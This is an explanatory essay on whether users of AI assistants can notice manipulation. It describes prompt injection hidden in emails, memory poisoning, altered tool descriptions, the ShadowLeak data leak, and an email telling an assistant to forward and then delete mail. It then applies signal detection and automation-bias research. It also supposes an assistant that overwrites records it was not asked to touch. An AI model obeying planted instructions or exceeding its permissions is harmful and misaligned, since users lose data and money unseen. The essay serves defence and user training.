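# Can users tell when an AI assistant has been manipulated, and can they be trained to?

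## How an assistant is manipulated and what its user can see

An AI assistant, also called an agent, is a computer system that carries out tasks for a person by reading material and using tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor. It is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use assistants to answer mail, plan trips, shop, screen job applicants and write software. Strangers wrote much of what an assistant reads, and some of them want it to do things its user never asked for. An assistant is compromised when one of them succeeds in changing its behaviour, often with no outward sign. Often only the user is in a position to notice, because the user knows what the request was and receives the result. What the user can notice depends first on how the manipulation works and where it leaves a trace.

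### From request to answer

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which people worked with deliberately compromised assistants, divides an assistant into four parts: a model that plans, tools that let it act, a perception component that turns files, web pages and messages into a form the model can process, and a memory that holds the current conversation and longer-lasting notes. When a bookkeeper at a small firm asks her assistant to summarise the morning's inbox and list what needs doing, the model plans a step, calls a tool, takes in the result, updates its memory and repeats the process until the task is finished.

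In the bookkeeper's case, the model fetches the text of new messages from the mail program, opens an attachment or two, perhaps checks its notes for the firm's suppliers, and then writes the summary. She sees her request and the summary. A product may also show some of the steps in between, but she handed the job over so that she wouldn't have to follow them. Li and colleagues describe this change of attitude as a move from asking "Is this safe?", as a person would of an unexpected email, to asking "Is this done?"

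Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a set of simulated attacks on shopping assistants, write the same cycle in a notation that makes the weak point easy to see. Call the user's task x. At step t the assistant observes something, oₜ (a web page, say), and takes an action, aₜ, which depends on the whole history so far:

hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ}  and  aₜ = A(hₜ)

The user's words are one item in that history. In the bookkeeper's case, x is a single sentence, and the observations are twenty emails, which anyone who knows her address could have sent. A stranger can phrase a sentence as an order as well as she can, and the assistant, as Wang and colleagues put it, has "no reliable mechanism" for treating her words as instruction and the rest as data.

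Prompt injection works because language models do not separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by contrast with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form on a website, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and user input to the database separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. They cannot do the same with a language model, which receives everything as one run of text and predicts the next token (a small piece of text) from all of it. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, label outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction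 that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 blog essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, had made the same diagnosis by comparing assistants to the 1960s telephone network. Callers could get free calls by whistling at 2,600 hertz into a pay phone, because the network carried its control signals on the same path as voices. The phone company eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Doing the same for an assistant would take away what makes it useful, because what it reads should affect its output. An email that reads "the meeting has moved to four", for example, should change the summary.

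OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that newer models are less likely to obey an attacker's bare command, and that attackers now use con artists' methods. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack to the company, an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It told the recipient's assistant that it had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system", and it worked half the time in testing. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. That claim comes from the company that sells ChatGPT, and it can only cover attacks that somebody discovered.

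### Where an outsider can get in

Li and colleagues distinguish three points of entry: what the assistant reads, what it remembers and the tools it uses.

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that an assistant reads, which the assistant follows as if its user had written it. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a person asks an assistant for help finding an apartment, and it recommends a listing that contains an instruction to pick that listing whatever the person wants. People may not see such instructions, because a browser or mail program displays a formatted page while the assistant may receive the underlying text. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda often found instructions hidden in comments in the page's code, text styled to be invisible,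 encoded text and zero-width characters. A user could read all the visible text in such an email without finding the instruction.

When an assistant has memory, a single message can affect later conversations. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the company Conscia says that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, whereas an assistant may recall a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that the attacker has nothing to do with. Suppose that in March the bookkeeper's assistant reads a message claiming that a regular supplier has changed banks, and stores the claim as a note. In April the supplier sends a genuine invoice, and the assistant's summary gives the false account number, even though no message in the April inbox is malicious. According to Kasabji, most demonstrations so far have come from security researchers,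 and attackers do not yet use the technique widely.

The model works out what each tool does and how to call it from a description in ordinary language, so anyone who can alter the description can steer the assistant. In one task set by Li and colleagues, participants asked a travel assistant for the best transport option. An altered description led the assistant to inflate a competitor's price so that the attacker's preferred company came out ahead, and the assistant gave orderly reasons for its recommendation. An altered mail tool could similarly make the bookkeeper's assistant copy every message to a stranger. Li and colleagues built attacks that worked nearly every time (98.9 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, a model now well out of date), so their cases show what an outsider can do but not how often it happens.

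### Mistake, manipulation or the assistant's own doing

If the bookkeeper notices that an account number in the summary differs from the one she has on file, the model may have mixed up two invoices, or an outsider may have planted the number. The assistant may also have gone beyond its instructions without anyone prompting it. For example, when asked only to summarise, it may have "tidied" the supplier records and overwritten the right number with a wrong one. OpenAI's definition of prompt injection requires a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI. *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, an essay on workplace security, groups together "a compromised agent, a poisoned model, or a misaligned recommendation", arguing that an employee's trust in a helpful tool makes the effects of any of them worse.

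The bookkeeper sees only a wrong number on the screen. If no warning or error message comes with it, it is a silent error, a wrong result or action with no visible sign of failure. She can notice the error without being able to identify its cause, and what she should do next depends on the cause. If the assistant made an ordinary mistake, she can correct the figure and carry on. If an outsider planted the number, the email is still in the inbox, or the note is still in the assistant's memory, and it may work again. It may also have set off other actions that she hasn't seen. She would do better to stop the assistant, keep the message as evidence and tell whoever looks after security. If the assistant overstepped by itself, there is no culprit to find in the inbox, and the remedy is to take away its permission to edit records.

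### Where the trace is

So far the bookkeeper has at least been able to see a wrong number. Mascellino reports that Barracuda's real-world examples include a case of this sort, in which a hidden block in an invoice email told the summarising assistant to add a fake priority action, a change to the supplier's payment details. The bookkeeper would see this task in her summary but not in the invoice itself, and if she rang the supplier on the number she has always used, she would learn that nobody had asked for the change. Barracuda sells email security, and Mascellino's report doesn't give a figure for how common such emails are, so the case is best taken as a sign that attackers try this.

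Even in this case, the user can tell little from the answer alone, because a fake task looks like a real one. To detect it, she has to check it against a source that the assistant did not supply and the attacker could not alter. An instruction to leave a message out of the summary would be even harder to catch, because she would have to go through the inbox herself.

In other cases the assistant's answer is correct, and the evidence of manipulation is in the record of its actions. The 2024 essay at Schneier on Security describes an email that tells the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an outside address, then delete them and the email itself. The bookkeeper gets a correct summary of the messages that remain. The forwarding may appear in the list of the assistant's tool calls, the mail server's log or the sent mail folder, though an assistant with permission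 to delete can remove some of these records too. Li and colleagues used a similar attack, in which a mail assistant sent private information in an automatic reply and then erased it.

A record is therefore useful only if the assistant cannot edit it and someone looks at it. David C advises developers to log tool use, calls to other services, and potentially all of the model's inputs and outputs. *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* points to a gap that such logging may leave. When the assistant only recommends a step and the employee carries it out, the application's log shows an ordinary decision by the employee. If the bookkeeper had changed the supplier's bank details because of the fake task, the accounting system would show her name and, in most firms, no mention of the assistant.

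Sometimes even the records a user can check show no trace of an attack. In 2025 the security company Radware disclosed an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that works through many sources and writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes one email with instructions hidden in tiny or white-on-white type. SecurityWeek explained that the attack was triggered when the user asked ChatGPT to summarise emails or research a topic from the inbox. The assistant then sent private data from the inbox in a request to a web address the attacker controlled. Because the request came from OpenAI's own servers, the defences on the user's computer and her employer's network could not detect it, and the interface showed no sign of it.

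In that case, the attacker and perhaps OpenAI had evidence of the leak. Our bookkeeper would have learned of it, if at all, from its consequences, such as a call from someone who knew things about her suppliers that an outsider shouldn't. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and it was fixed in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI has since described a mechanism meant to detect when a request would send information from a conversation to a third party, and either block the request or show the user the information and ask for confirmation.

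An assistant's summary of an inbox can be accurate in every line even when an attacker has stolen data from that inbox, so reading the summary more carefully won't reveal the theft. Shopping experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that such cases are not rare. Over 3,168 runs, they scored separately whether the attacker achieved his goal and whether the user's own task was unaffected. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half of the runs and left the task largely intact, so a user who checked only that the shopping was done would have missed them. In some other runs, the attacker's planted text ruined the task but gained him nothing, so a botched result is a poor sign of a successful attack. These rates do not carry over to daily life, because the assistants ran on models from 2025 in a mock shop and the researchers had selected their attack texts in trial runs.

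### A skill of people

"AI street smarts" is an informal name for a person's skill at judging when to trust, check, limit or stop an AI assistant. Training the assistant better can make it refuse more planted instructions, but does not improve the user's skill.

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) goes further than David C and calls general safeguards impossible with today's language models. The essay lists three things that keep even an overworked fast-food worker from handing over the cash drawer: general instincts, social learning and training for the particular situation. The list is meant to suggest ideas for better models, but it is also useful for thinking about users. People have had little time to form instincts about assistants or to learn from one another's losses (most participants in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed nothing wrong),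 so they probably depend more on training than fast-food workers do.

No established course appears to have that name. The closest title is the University of Utah's *AI Smarts for Everyday Life*, a lifelong-learning class on using AI tools for emails, schedules and résumés that also covers risks, including how to spot AI-generated fakes. People can at least see the fake they have to judge. The bookkeeper sees only a correct summary while her assistant forwards her messages, so she had to use her judgement earlier, when she decided what the assistant may do with her mail. David C passes on a rule for developers that also applies to her decision, which is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. By that rule, her assistant should not be able to forward or delete her messages while it is reading email from strangers.

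## The arithmetic of noticing a rare manipulation

Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for measuring how well people tell two kinds of case apart when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists have applied it to radiologists, juries and factory inspectors. It also fits the bookkeeper, who has to decide which of her assistant's summaries to query when an outsider has manipulated a few of them. It gives separate measures of her general level of suspicion and her skill at telling manipulated summaries from clean ones.

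### Skill and suspicion

The bookkeeper's hit rate is the share of manipulated cases that she flags. Her false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that she wrongly flags. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how the two rates are linked with a picture of two overlapping bell curves. Every summary looks odd to some degree. Some clean ones look very odd, since genuine suppliers do change banks, and some manipulated ones look ordinary. She flags a summary when its oddness passes a threshold, called the criterion. Her hit rate is the share of the manipulated curve that lies above the criterion, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

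d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of its midpoint, so z(0.5) is 0. Smaller proportions give negative values, and larger ones give positive values.

Suppose the bookkeeper flags 60 per cent of manipulated tasks and 5 per cent of clean ones. (These figures, and all the others about her below, are illustrative.) A table of the normal distribution gives z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.05) = −1.645, so

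d′ = 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.898, or about 1.9.

Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example has a hit rate of 93 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 31 per cent. Its d′ is 2.0, hardly more than the bookkeeper's. Almost all of the difference between the two people lies in the criterion, because the person in the example flags things much more readily. Comparing hit rates alone would make that person seem far better than the bookkeeper at spotting trouble.

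The bookkeeper could raise her hit rate in the same way. If she reads a frightening article about prompt injection and starts querying anything slightly unusual, her sensitivity may stay at 1.9 while her false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent. Her hit rate then rises from 60 to about 85 per cent. She catches more manipulations but also queries four times as many clean summaries, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

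Something similar may happen with people who know more about security. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, an eye-tracking experiment on phishing (fraudulent email that poses as genuine), participants who scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge had a higher hit rate, but their scores were not significantly related to d′, though a larger sample might show a relation.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a more extreme shift in language models checking another assistant's restaurant recommendations. They kept the recommendation and the wording of the evidence fixed, but varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its answer and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the restaurant it described. With the most detailed accounts, one of the five models wrongly rejected 96 per cent of correct recommendations, up from 58 per cent with no account. Labelling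 the evidence made such rejections much rarer but did not end them. Across all five models the hit rate was already above 99 per cent, so extra suspicion could improve it very little. The two most advanced models barely changed. People may well react differently, but the experiment shows that a checker with a near-perfect hit rate can be close to useless if it also rejects nearly all correct recommendations.

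Experiments on how people work with AI often report how accurate the final decisions were and how often people agreed with the system. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)* argues that these measures miss a shift in how much evidence people demand. To detect such a shift, researchers have to include clean cases and report false alarms.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and that researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers alone. d′ is also hard to estimate when each participant meets only one attack, because his hit rate can then only be 0 or 100 per cent, and z is infinite at both. Researchers can adjust the extreme rates or pool participants, but pooling is sound only when the participants are similar in skill and suspicion.

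For some attacks d′ is zero. When an assistant leaks an inbox and then summarises it accurately, as in the attack Radware disclosed, the summary is the same as it would have been without the leak. The two curves coincide, so the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate wherever the bookkeeper sets her criterion. If she queries 5 per cent of all summaries, she will query about 5 per cent of the leaks by chance. To reach 60 per cent of the leaks, she would have to query 60 per cent of all summaries.

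An average over several kinds of attack can hide this. If half of the attacks leave a visible trace and half leave none, the bookkeeper flags 60 per cent of the first half and 5 per cent of the second. Her overall hit rate is then 32.5 per cent, which could be mistaken for mediocre skill at detecting both kinds.

### One manipulated task in a thousand

Suppose now that the assistant carries out 1,000 tasks for her and an outsider has manipulated one of them. The share of manipulated cases, here 0.1 per cent, is the base rate. With a hit rate of 60 per cent she can expect to flag 0.6 of a manipulated task. She will also flag 5 per cent of the 999 clean ones, which is about 50. The chance that any one of her suspicions is right is therefore

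0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 49.95) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

People tend to find results like this surprising. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives a medical example, in which a patient tests positive for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, and the test is 99 per cent accurate. The patient's chance of being ill is about 1 per cent, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick. Axelsson admits that the answer surprised him too.

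He studied software that monitors a computer network for break-ins. He assumed a small installation with a million log entries a day, about 20 of which came from intruders. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to react to them. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems far more than the hit rate does.

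The bookkeeper, too, would gain more from learning which oddities are harmless than from learning more warning signs. If she caught every manipulation but still flagged 5 per cent of clean tasks, only 2 per cent of her suspicions would be right. Almost 11 per cent would be right if she kept her hit rate of 60 per cent and cut her false alarms to 0.5 per cent.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a colleague who never suspects anything is right about 999 tasks in 1,000, while the bookkeeper is right about 950.

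Suppose it takes one minute to check each task closely enough to reach these rates. A thousand minutes of checking catches 0.6 of a manipulation, so each catch takes 1,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1,667 minutes, or about 28 hours. She must also follow up about 84 flagged tasks for every real catch, which adds seven hours if each needs a five-minute phone call. If she would have read the summaries just as closely anyway, those seven hours are the only extra time. The example is optimistic in one respect, because it holds her hit rate at 60 per cent, while attention tends to decline over long stretches of monitoring and people miss rare targets more often.

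### When checking pays

If 1 in 20 tasks is manipulated, as might happen in a week when someone is targeting her firm, then 1,000 tasks include 50 manipulated ones. With the same skill, she flags 30 of these and about 48 clean ones, so 39 per cent of her suspicions are right, and each catch takes 33 minutes of checking.

The size of the loss matters just as much. Say her time costs $30 an hour and catching a manipulation prevents the whole loss. The expected saving per task is then the base rate times her hit rate times the loss. The cost is $0.50 for the minute she spends on every task, plus $2.50 for the five minutes she spends on each one she flags.

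| Base rate | Loss prevented by a catch | Expected saving per task | Cost of checking per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.12 | $0.63 |
| 1 in 20 | $200 | $6.00 | $0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $12.00 | $0.63 |

In the first row she loses money by checking. At that base rate, checking saves money only when the loss exceeds about $1,040. A wrong meeting time is unlikely to cost that much, but a payment meant for a supplier and sent to a thief easily could.

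The stakes should also change how readily she flags things. A box on signal detection in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people can adjust the criterion to the payoffs of hits and false alarms. How far they should adjust it follows from the same quantities. Write p for the base rate, L for the loss and k for the cost of a follow-up. A follow-up is worth making when what she sees is more probable under manipulation than in a clean case by a factor of at least

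β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [k ÷ (L − k)].

With p at 1 in 1,000 and a follow-up cost of $2.50, β is about 12.6 for a $200 loss, so she should flag only about 1 per cent of clean tasks and 35 per cent of manipulated ones. For a $20,000 loss, β drops to 0.12, and with the same sensitivity she should flag 56 per cent of clean tasks and 98 per cent of manipulated ones. If she phones about more than half of all clean payment tasks, her judgement saves little work, and she might as well phone about every one.

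### From suspicion to action

So far a flag has counted as a catch. In practice the bookkeeper must suspect something, run a check that could reveal the problem, read the result correctly and act in time. Her chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(success) = P(suspect) × P(useful check | suspect) × P(correct reading | useful check) × P(action in time | correct reading)

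Suppose she suspects 60 per cent of manipulations, runs a useful check in half of those cases, reads the result correctly in 80 per cent of those and acts in time in 70 per cent of those. She then prevents the harm about one time in six (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168). The 28 hours of checking per catch become 99 hours per manipulation stopped. Training her to suspect every manipulation would raise her success rate only to 28 per cent. If she instead always chose a useful check, it would rise to 34 per cent.

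Many natural checks could not reveal the problem. She might ask the assistant whether the account number is right, or ring the phone number printed in the suspicious email, but both would probably reassure her because the attacker can influence both answers. The last step depends on what the assistant has already done. She can stop a payment that is waiting for approval, but not recall a message the assistant has forwarded to a stranger.

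Participants in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a phishing experiment, correctly judged about three in four phishing emails and about three in four genuine ones. A hit rate of 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent give a d′ of about 1.35. Participants knew that their task was to tell the two apart, which people at work usually do not. But they asked for more information about only 8 per cent of phishing emails and 7 per cent of genuine ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.07. Their requests therefore hardly distinguished dangerous emails from safe ones, though some participants may have felt sure enough not to need a check. The 8 per cent is also a share of all phishing emails, not just those that people suspected, so it cannot be used directly as the second term in the chain.

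*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) found that people performed differently when judging messages than when deciding how to respond to them. A quiz that tests only whether people can identify fake emails therefore leaves out much of what determines whether they are harmed.

### Herley's case for ignoring advice

If checking usually costs more than it saves, people who don't bother may have a point. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued this about security advice in general. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in effort, day after day, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If H is the harm to a victim and Δp the amount by which the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming one, the advice is worth following only when

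cost of following it < Δp × H.

His main example is the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year and that each victim spent ten hours sorting it out. The average user therefore lost 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes a year. Inspecting addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if it prevented all phishing, following the advice would take users 164 times as much time as the attacks did. He valued one hour from every American internet user at a combined $2.6 billion, and thought that people who write security advice had been treating users' time as free.

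Herley left stolen money out of that calculation because banks appeared to refund nearly all of it. He thought users understood the risks better than experts did, because users respond to what usually happens while experts describe the worst case. He wanted less advice, ranked by importance and aimed at the people most at risk, but he did not tell people to ignore security policies.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested how well people make this trade-off. They gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money, told them its chance of being hacked, and offered them login codes by text message, which reduced the risk. Slightly more than half made the choice that paid best, given the time the codes took. Participants did far worse when the risk of a hack was 1 per cent than when it was highest, and most stuck with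 their first choice. Herley's users are therefore only partly rational, and they seem least rational when the risk is small. These participants knew the odds, but nobody tells the bookkeeper how often outsiders manipulate her assistant.

The obvious objection to Herley is that some losses are rare but ruinous. His formula can account for some of these, because H can be as large as the actual loss. At his phishing rate, a victim would have to lose more than 1,640 hours, most of a working year, before spending a minute a day reading addresses was worthwhile. Few phishing victims in 2009 lost that much, but a small firm that pays a large invoice to a thief might. Refunds are also less certain, and a bank cannot refund a leaked customer file at all. The American rule that Herley cites limits a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers, but a bookkeeper who enters a planted account number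 has approved the payment herself.

Averages also understate the harm of a loss from which the victim can't recover. A firm with $100,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $95,000 has an average loss of $95. Economists often assume that each halving of someone's money hurts equally. On that assumption, the firm should pay up to about $299 to eliminate the risk, roughly three times the average loss. The multiple rises further as the possible loss approaches everything the firm has. Checking last week's log may be enough to correct a calendar entry, but when the harm is irreversible, as with a stolen file, the check has to come before the action.

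Herley would probably answer that users have so much useless advice because people appeal to the worst case. Someone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster and ignoring its probability. That is a fair objection to telling the bookkeeper to scrutinise everything. If her assistant does 5,000 tasks a year, checking each for a minute would take 83 hours and cost $2,500. To be worth it, the checking would have to lower her yearly chance of a $20,000 loss by 12.5 percentage points. She could instead phone the supplier, on the number she already has, whenever bank details change. Ten such calls a year would take 50 minutes and cost $25, so they would need to lower the chance by only 0.125 percentage points. The calls would catch a planted account number even if the summary looked ordinary to her, but they would do nothing about an assistant that was forwarding her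 mail.

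## Experiments and accidents with older automation

The bookkeeper's hit rate was fixed at 60 per cent for convenience, but real hit rates vary. Psychologists have measured them since the 1940s in people who watched radar screens, autopilots and medical monitors. The rate depends heavily on how long a person has been watching, how rarely anything happens and how well the machine has worked so far. In a few of these experiments, someone had deliberately fed the machine false information, which makes them the closest older parallels to prompt injection.

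### Waiting for something that hardly ever happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully watch for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated the job in an experiment he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer on a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it moved two steps, and they had to press a key. Anyone paying attention could see the double steps, but the volunteers missed about 15 per cent of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

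This fall in performance is called vigilance decline. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and telling people how they were doing all reduced it. The last remedy is hard to apply to users of AI assistants, because nobody tells them about the manipulations they miss.

Unlike someone who watches a pointer for two hours, she reads a summary, does something else and reads another, so fatigue within a single watch probably matters less to her than rarity does. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested rarity by itself in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that imitated X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people had grown used to answering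 "nothing there" and answered faster.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong button out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group replied the same year with harder images and found that letting people correct their answers did not help much. They also found that false alarms fell as targets became rarer. In signal detection terms, people had kept most of their sensitivity but raised their criterion.

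A higher criterion is sensible up to a point. Under the formula for β, the bookkeeper should demand more evidence as manipulation gets rarer, but much less when a large payment is at stake. Rarity seems to raise people's criterion by itself, without any decision about the stakes. This affects professionals too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added known cancers to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent in a test set where half of the cases were cancers.

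One chance in a hundred is still ten times the base rate assumed for the bookkeeper. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied rates closer to hers, using records from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. According to *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, players found about 92 per cent of the forbidden items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, but only about 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent. The players had nothing at stake, and they may have known the rarest items less well. But an office worker doesn't know the latest trick for manipulating an assistant very well either. At a hit rate of 27 per cent, the bookkeeper would need 62 hours of checking per catch instead of 28.

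### A machine that usually works

Mackworth's volunteers had to find every signal themselves. A person who supervises automation leaves that job to a machine and has to notice when the machine fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied this with 40 people and a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

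For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 per cent or 56 per cent. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine caught roughly a third of its failures, while those with a changing routine caught roughly four fifths. The researchers called this reduced monitoring "complacency".

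In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every problem, however reliable the routine was. They missed problems when they had to watch the gauges while doing other work. This matters for AI assistants because people delegate a task so they can do something else. A study in which volunteers have only one assistant and one conversation to attend to probably overestimates how well people notice manipulation in everyday use.

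In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to the term "complacency", which implies blame. A person monitoring several things cannot watch all of them all the time. Even under the best possible schedule, they would check a reliable instrument only occasionally, and they would miss failures that fall between checks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove carelessness. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. The objection is a good one, and it is close to Herley's defence of people who ignore security advice. But an attacker who strikes a reliable system is still likely to do so between checks, whether or not the person monitoring it is careless.

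Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better machines would not remove the difficulty. She argued that designers automate a job because they regard people as slow and unreliable. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Mackworth had shown that people cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour when little happens. Taking over requires practised skill, which the operator loses because the machine now does the work. He also needs more skill than before, because something has already gone wrong when he has to step in.

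An automatic alarm can help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm has failed. Bainbridge also described checking a computer's decisions as "an impossible task" when the computer makes them because it can weigh more information than a person, or weigh it faster. The person can then judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators never get to practise on real failures.

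Her argument is about process plants with a few well-defined jobs, and it only partly applies to AI assistants. The bookkeeper knows her suppliers, so she can judge some of her assistant's results better than the assistant can. The argument applies fully when she delegates something she could not have done herself, such as comparing forty contracts or writing a program in a language she cannot read.

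### Following wrong advice

In the examples so far, the machine failed to warn of a problem. A machine can also give a wrong instruction, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both kinds of failure together. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for evidence. A person makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and an error of commission when they follow the aid's recommendation although other evidence contradicts it.

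Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with on-screen gauges that were always right. Half of the students also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. It missed 6 of 100 events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of those six events, and students with the aid to 59 per cent. In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

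Because the students had no flying careers at stake, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*. The pilots missed a little over half of the automation failures that came without a warning. In one event, a message announced an engine fire while the engine's other indicators were normal. Every pilot who dealt with the message shut the engine down, though in interviews they said that such a message alone would not be enough to justify doing so. About two thirds of the pilots remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Users' later reports may therefore be unreliable, since a person who has been deceived may sincerely remember having checked.

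The same group found that two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the two lines of research together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, that practice on the task does not eliminate complacency, and that telling people to verify the aid does not reliably prevent automation bias. They attributed both problems to people shifting their attention away from sources that have not needed it. In some experiments, participants opened every display they needed and looked at the figure that contradicted the aid, but did not take it in and followed the wrong advice. So a log showing that a user opened the relevant email would be poor evidence that she checked it. Exposing people to failures during training seems to do more than warning them about failures,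 though the training trials are needed to show how much more.

The size of the bias depends heavily on the setting. *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled medical studies in which a computer gave advice to clinicians. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice, a much smaller effect than the one in Skitka's simulation. Clinicians often had their own opinion of the case before they saw the computer's advice, whereas Skitka's students had an aid that made it unnecessary to form one. A user who asks an assistant to read her mail is closer to the students' position.

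### Thirty-four hours in the wrong place

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Within an hour, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver beeped for about a second, then switched from using satellite signals to estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading, a method called dead reckoning. Two small abbreviations on its screen indicated the change. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west. At about 10.25 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

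Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board estimated in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), that repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

The officers conscientiously plotted the position every hour, but they took it from the GPS receiver and compared it with other displays that depended on the same receiver. The readings therefore agreed, and the checks did not reveal the error. The autopilot had an alarm that was supposed to sound if the satellite position drifted away from its own dead reckoning. But the receiver had also fallen back on dead reckoning, so the alarm was comparing two versions of the same estimate and did not sound.

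The bridge also had a working Loran-C receiver a few steps away, which calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land. The investigators concluded that officers who regularly compared the two receivers should have seen the discrepancy, which grew every hour. The echo sounder would have shown far shallower water than the chart showed for the planned route, but its alarm was set to a depth of zero.

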